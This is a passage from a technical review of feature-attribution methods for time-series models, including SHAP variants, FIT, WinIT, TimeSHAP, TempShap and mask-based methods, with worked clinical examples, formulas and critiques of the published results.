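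*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. It applies to methods whose attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, and that explain each function separately when the model is a sum of single-input functions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any behaviour near the patient's inputs and any attribution, there is a model that behaves that way and receives that attribution. A reader who uses the attribution to decide whether raising an input would raise the output therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

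The proof assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions and that the baseline includes values far from the patient. It also concerns the worst case, but trained models were mostly no easier to interpret in the paper's experiments. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on this task. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change in the input.

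VARSHAP replaces the dataset with random noise around the patient's own values. It scores an input by how much knowing its value reduces the variance of the output. This removes the dependence on distant patients, but it also changes the question. In a linear model with weight w, the size of the score is

w² × variance of the noise

which is the same for a patient with a heart rate of 140 as for one with 70. It measures how sensitive the model is to heart rate, while SHAP measures how far heart rate moved this patient's risk from the average. A comparison with the average has to change when the average does. A hospital that wants to compare SHAP maps from January and June should therefore use the same background records for both. VARSHAP has its own trouble with time series, because it adds independent noise to each input, which would make a smooth heart-rate trace jagged. Gajewski and colleagues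 acknowledge that independent noise is a simplification.

### Two readings and three models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that common methods confuse direct effects with effects that pass through a later reading. It tests them on three models with an earlier reading x₁ and a later reading x₂:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

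f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the later reading is δx₁ plus noise, so the series is autocorrelated. For f₃ it is exactly δx₁. The bracket is then always zero, and f₃ gives the same output as f₁ on all the data. According to the paper, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂. These are its global scores for x₁:

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
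|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

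The scores do not support the paper's broad claim about autocorrelation. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods correctly score x₁ at zero under f₁ and above zero under f₂. Only ShapTime clearly fails under f₁. The paper treats any score above zero as a detected effect, so TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ counts as a failure and Dynamask's 0.01 under f₂ counts as a success.

One of the paper's theorems states that SHAP credits x₁ under f₁ with either unrestricted or matched draws. The KernelSHAP score of 0.00 contradicts this for unrestricted draws, and so does the formula for linear models, weight times (value minus mean), because x₁ has no weight in f₁. The supporting calculation in the appendix measures how far the expected output moves when only x₁ is known. On average that is

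|βδ| × the mean distance of x₁ from its average

This is the effect of revealing x₁ with matched draws, which use x₁ to predict x₂. If both readings average zero, the SHAP value of x₁ with matched draws is βδx₁/2, so the theorem holds for that version. Autocorrelation therefore causes the misplaced credit in the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, but not in the version that ignores them.

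FIT and WinIT, which replace a removed reading with one generated from the observed data, give a score of zero under all three models. They therefore miss the real effect in f₂ and do no better here than a method that always outputs zero.

That leaves f₃, where every SHAP-based and gradient method in the table gives x₁ a score above zero. Multiplying out the formula gives

f₃ = (β + γ)x₂ − γδx₁

so x₁ does have a weight in the model. If a faulty sensor changed x₁ alone, the output would change. The paper calls the non-zero scores a failure because no such mismatch occurs in the data.

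Its rule is that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once all the others are known. But when x₂ is exactly δx₁, each reading determines the other, so by this rule both inputs should score zero even though the output varies. Ablation studies have the same weakness with overlapping inputs.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of draw depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data that excluded body mass index. Body mass index got no credit with unrestricted draws, but it got some with matched draws because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

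Giving credit to an input the model doesn't use is unhelpful to a rejected loan applicant, since changing that input cannot change the decision. Chen and colleagues moved applicants' highest-scoring inputs to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when unrestricted draws, rather than matched draws, had produced the ranking. Biologists looking for the genes behind a drug response care less about which of several correlated genes a particular model uses. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, matched draws found more of those 40 than unrestricted draws did.

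Each choice has a drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that matched draws require a second model of how the inputs relate to each other, while unrestricted draws test the model being explained on unfamiliar inputs. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) measured the first drawback on artificial movement data. They calculated a separate set of correct Shapley values for each kind of draw and graded every method against the set it was meant to estimate. Generating the missing inputs from the visible ones improved explanations only when the generating model was accurate.

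The choice between unrestricted and matched draws can change which visits in a patient's history appear to matter. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains a survival model called Dynamic-DeepHit on records of 312 patients with liver disease. Unrestricted draws put all the credit on the last time step, while matched draws gave more to earlier ones. The paper warns that unrestricted draws may overrate recent readings. However, f₁, which uses only the last reading, would produce the same pair of maps, so the maps alone cannot show whether Dynamic-DeepHit uses the history. On artificial data with known answers, matched draws halved the error for another model, DySurv, but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit.

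The two proposed remedies differ on the same point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately test the model outside the data support to find hidden dependence, while *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* requires explanations to depend only on the model's behaviour within that support. The table applies both rules to x₁. The last column shows the average distance between the actual output and the mean output when draws matched on x₂ replace x₁.

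| Model | Ordinary SHAP average | SHAP average after column shuffling | Distance with matched draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Either rule detects the first model's dependence on x₁. The ordinary average misses this dependence because it evaluates the model outside the data support but averages the results only over points inside it.

The rules give different results for f₃ because they test different things. Column shuffling tests whether the model uses x₁ for any combination of inputs, which matters if a sensor might fail or new patients might differ from past ones. Matched draws test whether x₁ gives the model any information that x₂ does not, in data like those already collected. Matched draws are more useful to a hospital deciding which measurement to stop taking, provided it removes only one at a time, because either reading in f₃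 would appear dispensable.

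## Scoring each time step by removing inputs

Methods that hide part of a sequence and rerun the model need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even on a model that a hospital has bought and cannot inspect. The designer has to decide how many cells to hide at once, which predictions to compare, and what values to substitute for the hidden cells. The last decision again means choosing between unrestricted and matched draws.

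### FIT: why a prediction moved

Suppose a patient's risk score rises from 5% at 13:00 to 20% at 14:00, after four new readings. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced FIT (Feature Importance in Time) to identify which new readings account for such a change.

FIT measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

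where P and Q are two sets of predicted probabilities and the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The divergence is zero if the predictions agree and grows as they move apart. With X(t) for all readings up to time t and x(i, t) for the new reading of variable i, the score is

I(i, t) = KL( p(y | X(t)) ‖ p(y | X(t−1)) ) − KL( p(y | X(t)) ‖ p(y | X(t−1), x(i, t)) )

The first term is the whole change since the previous hour, and the second is the part that remains unexplained when only variable i has a new reading.

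To calculate the remainder, the software needs values for the other three vital signs at 14:00. It gets them from a generator, a second neural network trained to predict the next readings from past readings. The generator draws values that fit both the patient's history and the one known reading. The model makes a prediction for each draw, and the software averages the predictions.

In the example, the whole change from 5% to 20% has a divergence of 0.140. If the new blood pressure alone gives an average risk of 17%, the remainder is 0.003 and blood pressure scores 0.137. If the new heart rate alone gives 8%, the remainder is 0.071 and heart rate scores 0.068. The two scores add up to more than 0.140, so they are not shares of the change. A score can also be negative. If the heart rate alone gave a risk of 3%, further from 20% than the old prediction of 5%, it would score about −0.085.

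FIT scores every variable at every prediction time, but only at lag 0. If low blood pressure at 14:00 raises the risk at 16:00, the 14:00 reading gets no credit for that increase. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that delayed effects would need a longer comparison and a generator that covers several steps. FIT also explains only why a risk score changed, not why it is high. If low blood pressure keeps a patient at 20% risk all night, the total change is zero every hour and no reading can score above zero.

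Because FIT's generator produces matched draws, FIT can assign importance to a variable that the model ignores if that variable correlates with one the model uses.

FIT took 353 seconds to explain every hour of 200 intensive care stays, each with 27 variables over 48 hours, compared with 126 seconds for integrated gradients. The appendix to *What went wrong and when?* also tests replacements for FIT's generator that need less computation, using artificial data in which the important readings are known. Scores based on the generator separated important readings from unimportant ones at 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating the previous reading instead gave 0.53, and using the mean gave 0.48.

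### WinIT: effects that arrive late

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, deal with delays by comparing a reading with later predictions as well. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), scores the reading of variable i at time a for the prediction at time b as a difference:

I(i, a, b) = R(i, a to b) − R(i, a + 1 to b)

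Here R(i, a to b) is the size of the change in the prediction at b when variable i is hidden from a through b. If a and b are the same hour, nothing is subtracted. The whole stretch must be hidden because later readings of the variable carry much of the same information as the reading at a.

Suppose that blood pressure falls at 14:00 and the model reacts at 16:00. The changes in the 16:00 risk could be:

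| Blood pressure missing | Change in risk (points) | Reading scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 to 16:00 | 12 | 13:00 | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| 14:00 to 16:00 | 12 | 14:00 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| 15:00 to 16:00 | 1 | 15:00 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 16:00 only | 1 | 16:00 | 1 |

The 14:00 reading accounts for nearly all of the total score. The scores add up to 12, which is the effect of hiding the whole stretch, because the intermediate terms cancel.

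WinIT also uses a generator, which predicts the missing stretch from everything before it. The generator does not use the other variables' readings during the stretch, so a variable that the model ignores scores zero. But it may therefore generate a normal heart rate for hours in which the patient's blood pressure was collapsing.

FIT keeps one new reading and hides the others, while WinIT hides one variable and keeps the others. The difference matters when inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose either a fast heart rate or fast breathing is enough to raise the risk to 20%, and both begin at 14:00. Either one alone explains the change, so FIT gives each full credit. Hiding only one leaves the risk at 20%, so WinIT gives both zero. Shapley values would split the credit equally.

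WinIT now has a score for each combination of variable, reading time and prediction time. Leung and colleagues then average over the next N predictions, usually ten, to get one score per reading. Averaging hides which prediction the reading affected and dilutes brief effects. If the 14:00 reading matters only to the 16:00 prediction, its score of 11 becomes 1.1. The window of N predictions must still be long enough to include the delay between a reading and its effect, and the running time grows in proportion to N. With ten predictions and three random draws for each, as in the paper, a 48-hour stay with four vital signs takes about 5,200 model runs.

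### TimeSHAP: events, variables and cells

Bank fraud often leaves traces over several visits to an account. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a model that reads a client's logins, transactions and changes to account settings, and predicts whether a thief has taken over the account. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes events one at a time and carries a summary of the past forward. Ordinary SHAP software changes only the newest event, not this summary, so it assigns all the importance to that event. TimeSHAP changes inputs across the whole sequence, replacing those it hides with average values from the training data.

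TimeSHAP can treat events, variables or cells as the players, the units that share the credit in a Shapley calculation. A small example shows the difference. A model forecasts a patient's breathing rate at 15:00 from heart rate and blood pressure at 13:00 and 14:00. With all four cells at baseline, it forecasts 16 breaths per minute. For this patient, the 13:00 heart rate adds 1 and the 14:00 heart rate adds 4, while the 13:00 blood pressure subtracts 1 and the 14:00 blood pressure adds 2. The forecasts for all 16 coalitions, or sets of revealed cells, are:

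| Heart rate revealed | No blood pressure | 13:00 only | 14:00 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| 13:00 only | 17 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| 14:00 only | 20 | 19 | 22 | 21 |
| Both | 21 | 20 | 23 | 22 |

Each cell's effect on the forecast is the same in every coalition, so the Shapley values of the cells are 1, 4, −1 and 2. If the players are variables, heart rate gets 5 and blood pressure gets 1. If the players are events, 14:00 gets 6 and 13:00 gets 0 because the effects of the two 13:00 readings cancel out.

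The number of coalitions doubles with every player, and half of the bank's sequences had more than 138 events. TimeSHAP therefore groups old events. It first treats the newest event as one player and all older events as another, and calculates their Shapley values from four coalitions. It then moves the boundary between them back one event at a time until the older group's value falls below a threshold. The events in that older group then count as a single player.

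With a threshold of 0.025 on the fraud score, this shortened the median sequence to 14 players. It also made the results more stable, though they still varied a lot. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the Shapley values fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean.

Scoring single cells requires further grouping. TimeSHAP finds the most important events and variables, keeps the cells where they intersect as separate players, and merges the rest. In the paper's illustration, this reduces 600 cells to 13 players.

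Averaged over the sequences that the model flagged as fraud, the newest event supplied 41% of the score, and events more than five steps back contributed almost nothing. But in one account with a fraud score of 0.84, the newest transaction contributed only 0.001. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events earlier, before a login and a transfer. An analyst who relied on the average would have checked the wrong event. The averages did reveal that the model gave a lot of weight to clients' age. Bento and colleagues then audited the model and found that its rate of false alarms differed for older clients.

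### WindowSHAP: blocks of hours

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni et al., 2023) criticises TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest events matter least. This assumption affects running time more than accuracy. If an early event is important, the importance of the group containing it stays above the threshold, so TimeSHAP keeps moving the group's boundary back and ends up with many players, which take longer to score. It can miss early events only if their effects cancel, for example +0.3 and −0.3.

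WindowSHAP merges neighbouring hours anywhere in the sequence, separately for each variable. The simplest version uses blocks of equal length. With six-hour blocks, the hospital model has 16 players instead of 96, few enough to evaluate all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coalitions. On data with 62 variables over 120 hours, merging ten hours at a time cut the computing time by 80%.

The software then divides each block's value equally among its hours. In the breathing example, each heart-rate reading in a two-hour block gets 2.5 instead of the correct 1 and 4, and each blood pressure reading gets 0.5 instead of −1 and 2. The total is right, but the map no longer shows which hour mattered or that one reading lowered the forecast.

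Two other versions are designed to place the blocks better. Sliding WindowSHAP moves a block along the sequence, compares the hours inside it with those outside at each position, and averages the results for each hour. Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with each variable's whole history as one block and halves any block whose value exceeds a threshold. For one patient, it split heart rate into an early half that pointed towards survival and a late half that pointed towards death, while ordinary SHAP scattered positive and negative values over single hours.

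Opposite values within a block cancel, which Nayebi and colleagues consider an advantage because such values are often noise, but they may also be real effects. If a variable raises the risk in the morning and lowers it by the same amount in the evening, the first block, which covers the whole day, has a value of zero, so Dynamic WindowSHAP never splits it.

Researchers have tried many other ways of drawing the boundaries. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also merges variables that depend on each other and starts a new time segment where the distribution of the data shifts. But using fewer players does not always save time. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, GroupSegment-SHAP needed only about 800 model runs but took 64 seconds, mostly to work out the groups, while their own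 cell-by-cell method made 111,000 runs in half a second.

### PAX-TS: small changes instead of removal

A forecaster's user may want to know what would raise tomorrow's peak, which is a question about small changes. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, change each reading by up to 10% and leave the rest of the sequence almost intact. To avoid an isolated jump, they also move the neighbouring readings:

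new value = old value × (1 + α × closeness × similarity)

Here α is the size of the change, such as +10%. Closeness is 1 at the chosen step and falls with distance, reaching zero beyond two steps. Similarity is the smaller of the two readings divided by the larger, so a neighbour with a very different value changes less. If heart rate is steady at 100, a 10% increase at one hour raises it to 110 at that hour, 107.8 one hour away and 103.7 two hours away.

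The software runs the model on the changed input and divides the change in the forecast by the distance between the old and new inputs. It repeats this for six values of α, three increases and three decreases, then reverses the sign of the results for decreases and averages all six. The user chooses which property of the forecast to track, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at one step. Tracking every step gives a matrix with input times on one axis and forecast times on the other.

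On monthly rainfall data, the matrix for the most accurate model had diagonal stripes twelve months apart, which means each forecast month depended on the same month of the year before. Averaging over the forecast steps would nearly flatten this pattern. A less accurate model had a single vertical line because it relied almost entirely on the latest month. Kreuzer and colleagues found such a line in 24 of 60 combinations of model and dataset. The average error of those combinations was 96% of a naive forecast's, compared with 42% for the 12 with clear diagonals.

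Small changes to an input can miss the main reason for a prediction. Suppose a model raises its forecast whenever heart rate exceeds 120, and the patient's heart rate is 150. Changing that reading by 10% up or down keeps it above 120, so heart rate scores zero even though it caused the high forecast. A percentage change also has no effect on a reading of exactly zero, which is an average reading in rescaled data.

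### TempShap: which cells reduced the error

Zhao and colleagues use single cells as players, but their method, TempShap, divides up the forecast's accuracy instead of the forecast itself. For window n and horizon h, the payoff of a coalition S is the negative squared error,

v(S) = −(Y − Ŷ(S))²

where Y is the value that actually occurred and Ŷ(S) is the forecast when only the cells in S have their real values. The other cells take their training averages. A positive Shapley value means that the cell reduced the error.

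If the patient's actual breathing rate at 15:00 was 21, the forecasts in the earlier table give these payoffs:

| Heart rate revealed | No blood pressure | 13:00 only | 14:00 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25 | −36 | −9 | −16 |
| 13:00 only | −16 | −25 | −4 | −9 |
| 14:00 only | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Revealing the 14:00 heart rate first raises the payoff from −25 to −1, a gain of 24. Revealing it after one other cell gains 16, 32 or 8, an average of 18⅔. Revealing it after two others gains 24, 0 or 16, an average of 13⅓, and revealing it last gains 8. The four positions are equally likely, so its Shapley value is (24 + 18⅔ + 13⅓ + 8) / 4 = 16. The same calculation gives 4 for the 13:00 heart rate, −4 for the 13:00 blood pressure and 8 for the 14:00 blood pressure. The four values sum to 24, the improvement from −25 with no cells revealed to −1 with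 all four revealed.

A model with 96 cells has too many coalitions for this, so TempShap samples random orders. It reveals the cells one by one, records each change in the payoff, and then repeats the process in the reverse order. With m such pairs, the estimate for cell c is

φ(c) ≈ (1/m) Σ ½ × [ gain of c in the order + gain of c in the reverse order ]

In the example, one pair is enough:

| Cell | Gain in this order | Gain in reverse | Average |
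|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 13:00 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Heart rate 14:00 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Blood pressure 13:00 | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| Blood pressure 14:00 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that a single pair of orders gives the exact values if the forecast is a constant plus a separate contribution from each cell. The squared error of such a forecast involves cells only singly or two at a time, and for any two cells, each comes first in one of the two orders. Other models need more pairs. With 32 pairs, the estimates were within about 5% of a reference calculation for five of the six non-linear models in the paper, but 36% off for the sixth, which forecast exchange rates.

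Using the error as the payoff means that nobody can calculate the attributions until the outcome is known. For a forecast 24 hours ahead, that is a day later. The outcome can also change the attributions completely when the inputs and the forecast of 22 stay the same:

| Actual rate | Heart rate 13:00 | Heart rate 14:00 | Blood pressure 13:00 | Blood pressure 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 | 16 | −4 | 8 |
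| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | −4 | −16 | 4 | −8 |

If the actual rate is 19, it lies halfway between the baseline forecast of 16 and the real forecast of 22. The four readings moved the forecast by 6 but did not make it more accurate, so they all score zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore call TempShap retrospective. A nurse who wants to know now why the forecast is 22 needs the prediction-based values of 1, 4, −1 and 2.

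In symbols, TempShap's two profiles are:

when variable i acts: g(i, k) = average of |φ| over windows and horizons, for each lag k

how much it matters: D(i, h) = average of |φ| over windows and lags, for each horizon h

Both average over windows, so neither shows how importance changes with prediction time. If a variable matters only at lag 2 in half of the windows and only at lag 20 in the other half, g has two peaks of half the true height. The paper also reports the profile's centre, which would be lag 11, where the variable never matters. An analyst could avoid this by grouping the windows by date or regime and averaging within each group.

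The squared error also gives unusual windows more influence. If the readings move the forecast twice as far and the outcome is also twice as far from the baseline, the attributions are four times as large. This had little effect on the timing, since the centre of the lag profile moved by at most 0.3 steps when Zhao and colleagues used the forecast itself as the payoff. The effect may be small because the choice of payoff changes how much a window counts but not which of its cells matter most. In the breathing example, the error-based values for an actual rate of 21 are exactly four times the prediction-based ones.

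### Choosing what replaces a missing reading

TimeSHAP and TempShap fill gaps with averages, which can produce a flat stretch that no patient would have. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows real values from similar windows instead. With K similar windows, a cell's score is

Φ = (1/K) Σ [ f(original window) − f(window with the borrowed value) ]

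Borrowing replacement values needs no second neural network, although a single borrowed reading may still leave a jump in the series. The paper also allows borrowing short segments, which reduces this problem.

In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that whatever replaces a removed input often dominates the explanation. They divide a heartbeat recording into the waves that cardiologists use, and a generator redraws a removed wave so that it joins up with the rest of the signal. By default it takes the removed wave's features from healthy patients, so each score shows how far the patient's own wave moved the prediction from normal. Age and sex are scored the same way, which puts their influence on the same scale as the waves. The full calculation is slow, so they also train a network that estimates the scores about a thousand times faster, but less accurately on data with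 little structure.

The evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters is mixed. It made a large difference to FIT's scores for single readings. In TempShap, using random draws instead of averages moved the centre of the lag profile by at most 1.4 steps. Matched replacements moved it by about one step or less in eight of nine cases and by three steps in the other. But the centre is a coarse summary of many windows, so it can change little even when the maps for single windows change a great deal.

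### Explaining every prediction

The methods differ in which time axes they keep and in how often they run the model. The table uses the papers' own settings where they give them, for 24 hours of four vital signs:

| Method | Time axes | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | prediction time | about 96 × number of random draws |
| WinIT | reading time and prediction time, before averaging | about 2,400 |
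| TimeSHAP | lag | up to 32,000 |
| WindowSHAP, six-hour blocks | lag, in blocks | 65,536 |
| PAX-TS | lag and horizon | 577 |
| TempShap, 32 pairs | lag and horizon | 6,208 |

FIT and WinIT explain all 24 hourly predictions with this much computation, while the other methods explain only one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to every prediction in a sequence by explaining each one from the steps up to that point, which multiplies the computation by the number of predictions. SurvSHAP(t), a method for survival models, instead gives separate values for each future time on a patient's predicted survival curve.

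A separate map for every prediction can also be hard to read. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compares heat maps made five minutes apart for two patients who were already in circulatory failure. The maps differed considerably, although the patients' condition had probably changed little. Part of the difference may be sampling noise, because GradientSHAP, the method used to make the maps, picks its baselines at random. Running it twice on the same prediction would show how much noise the sampling adds.

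## Scoring each time step with gradients, masks and built-in weights

A hospital that has its model's parameters can do more than hide readings and rerun the model. It can score all 96 cells with one gradient calculation, or use an optimisation program to search for a small set of cells that preserves a prediction. It can also choose a model whose own weights serve as scores.

### Integrated gradients with part of the record kept

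Integrated gradients usually start from a baseline of zero, so every point on the path is the patient's record multiplied by some α between 0 and 1. Suppose heart rate over four hours is 0, 0, 2 and 2 standard deviations above average. Halfway along the path it is 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the jump is half as high but still comes at the third hour. Jang and colleagues point out that the method therefore never computes gradients for a record with a different pattern, such as one where the third reading is average and the fourth is still high. The scaled-down records may also be ones that would never occur in real data.

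Their method, TIMING, keeps random segments of the record at their real values and moves only the other cells up from zero. With a mask M that is 1 for cells that move and 0 for cells that stay, the score of variable i at time t is

TIMING(i, t) = x(i, t) × ∫₀¹ E[ ∂F(αMx + (1 − M)x) / ∂x(i, t) | M(i, t) = 1 ] dα

Here Mx is the cell-by-cell product of the mask and the record, F is the probability of the predicted class, and E is an average over random masks for which the scored cell changes.

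The earlier model that outputs the smaller of two inputs shows what this changes. With inputs of 1 and 3, plain integrated gradients give the first input all the credit. Suppose instead that each input moves or stays with equal probability:

| Inputs that move | Score of first input | Score of second input |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | not scored |
| Second only | not scored | 1 |
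| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

The second input now gets some credit, because the output would fall if that input alone dropped below 1. But the scores add up to 1.5, and the output rose by only 1. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that with TIMING, attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

Running a full path for every mask would be slow, so TIMING draws a new mask at each point of a single path. This takes about 0.04 seconds per hospital patient. By default, each mask has 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. In the paper's deletion test on hospital data, TIMING beat plain integrated gradients by 7%. A version that kept random single cells instead of segments gained about half as much. Segments still create abrupt edges, such as where a real reading of 2 meets a shrunken one of 0.2, so the path may leave the data support.

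### Time steps first, variables second

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested methods on artificial data with 50 variables and 50 time steps and found a different fault. Most methods found the time steps that mattered but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. The maps were much better when the researchers treated the series as an image and used a network designed for images, though they could not explain why.

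Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any method that produces a map R(X) for a record X:

time score(t) = Σ |R(X) − R(X with step t set to zero)|

variable score(i) = Σ |R(X) − R(X with variable i set to zero)|

The sums include all cells of the map. A cell's final score is its time score multiplied by its variable score. To save computation, TSR calculates variable scores only at steps whose time score exceeds a threshold. Without a threshold, the hospital model would need 121 maps: the original, one for each of the 24 hours and one for each of the 96 cells.

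That count assumes that TSR masks a variable at one hour at a time, as the paper's wording suggests. The formula instead sets the variable's whole history to zero, which would prevent the scores from showing when each variable matters. Suppose heart rate matters only in the first hour and blood pressure only in the second, and both matter equally. Both hours then have the same time score and both variables have the same variable score, so all four cells get the same product, whereas masking each cell separately gives the correct map.

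TSR also measures changes in the map rather than in the output. If R is the plain gradient and the model is linear, the gradient is the same for every input, so every cell scores zero.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, avoid this problem by measuring the output directly:

score(i, k) = |f(X) − f(X without lag k)| × |f(X) − f(X without variable i at lag k)|

WinTSR rescales the time scores before multiplying. It needs no gradients. Instead, it hides readings by replacing them with random draws from a normal distribution, which ignore autocorrelation. With 121 model runs, the hospital gets a separate map for each forecast horizon.

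Multiplying by the time score can erase real effects. In the earlier breathing example, the effects of the two 13:00 readings cancel out. Replacing both with baseline values therefore doesn't change the output, so the hour's time score is zero and both readings score zero. Each 14:00 reading scores its effect (4 or 2) multiplied by that hour's time score.

### Learning which cells to keep

Two readings may matter only in combination, and testing cells one at a time can miss this. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for a whole set of cells at once. Their method, Dynamask, gives every cell a weight m between 0 and 1 and blends its reading with a local average:

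new value = m × reading + (1 − m) × average of the same variable over nearby hours

A weight of 1 keeps the reading and a weight of 0 replaces it. The average can cover hours on both sides or only past hours, and a third version blurs the series more strongly as m falls. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights for one patient to minimise

error + λₐ × size penalty + λ꜀ × jump penalty

where

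error = Σ (prediction from the new values − original prediction)²

size penalty = Σ (sorted weights − target)²

jump penalty = Σ |m(i, t + 1) − m(i, t)|

For classifiers, the method replaces the squared error with a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The target in the size penalty is a list of zeros followed by ones, and the user chooses the share of ones. For the hospital model, a share of one eighth means 84 zeros and 12 ones. The penalty is zero only if exactly 12 cells have a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so it limits the number of marked cells and discourages weights in between. λₐ typically grows a thousandfold during the search, so the search at first mostly favours cells that preserve the prediction and later forces each weight towards 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar can repeat the search for several shares and keep the smallest share with an acceptable error.

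Local averages smooth out changes within a record but keep its overall level. If a patient's heart rate is 140 all day, the average of nearby hours is also 140, so replacing every reading changes nothing. This gives Dynamask no basis for marking heart rate, even if it is the main cause of the high risk score.

### Learning the replacement as well

A local average can also remove a pattern that is normal for the data. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, illustrates this with a series that has regular small spikes and one larger spike at the end. Even if only the large spike matters, smoothing away a small spike makes the series look unusual, and if the prediction changes as a result, the small spike will seem important. A better replacement would be another small spike.

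Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a neural network N to produce the replacements together with the mask:

new value = m × reading + (1 − m) × N(record)

objective = λ₁ × Σ|m| + λ₂ × Σ|N(record)| + error

The first term keeps the mask small. The second pulls replacements towards zero, the average of a rescaled variable. Without the second term, the network could copy the whole record and set every weight to 0, which would leave the prediction unchanged and mark nothing as important. ExtremalMask has no target share and no jump penalty.

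The second term does not completely rule out copying. With both λs at 1, Enguehard's default, the penalty for marking a cell is 1, while the penalty for copying a reading half a standard deviation from average is only 0.5. If the network learned to copy such readings, they would score zero however much the model relied on them. This was probably rare in Enguehard's test on artificial data, because raising λ₂ to 10 greatly increased the penalty for copying but hardly changed the results. Raising λ₁, the weight on the mask, from 1 to 10 had a much larger effect, cutting the average share of important cells found from 0.75 to 0.16.

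The learned replacement may also matter less than the paper's title suggests. On hospital data, a version that always used zero as the replacement did almost as well as the full method and much better than Dynamask. Enguehard suggests that many measurements vary little within a patient's stay, so replacing them with the patient's own average hides little. Among the learned versions, a network that read only past hours did slightly better than one that read the whole record.

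*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements can still be unrealistic, or too similar to the original values to be a useful test. Its method trains the replacements to resemble records of a different kind while staying within the range of the data.

Neither Dynamask nor ExtremalMask shows whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Jang and colleagues found that recent mask methods, including ExtremalMask, tend to give zero importance to readings that count against the predicted class. A clinician looking at a high risk score would then see the readings that raised it but not the ones that lowered it.

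### What the smoothness penalty removes

Dynamask's jump penalty favours maps in which importance changes slowly, which could hide exactly the changes that a time-indexed explanation is meant to show. Its effect depends on the type of change. For one variable over 24 hours:

| Importance over the day | Jump penalty |
|---|---|
| One hour at midday | 2 |
| Six consecutive hours around midday | 2 |
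| Six separate hours | 12 |
| From midday until the end | 1 |
| Steady rise from 0 to 1 over the day | 1 |

A lasting switch at midday gets the same penalty as a gradual rise, so blurring the switch doesn't lower the penalty. Squaring the jumps would change this, because one jump of 1 would add 1 to the penalty, while four jumps of 0.25 would add only 0.25 in total.

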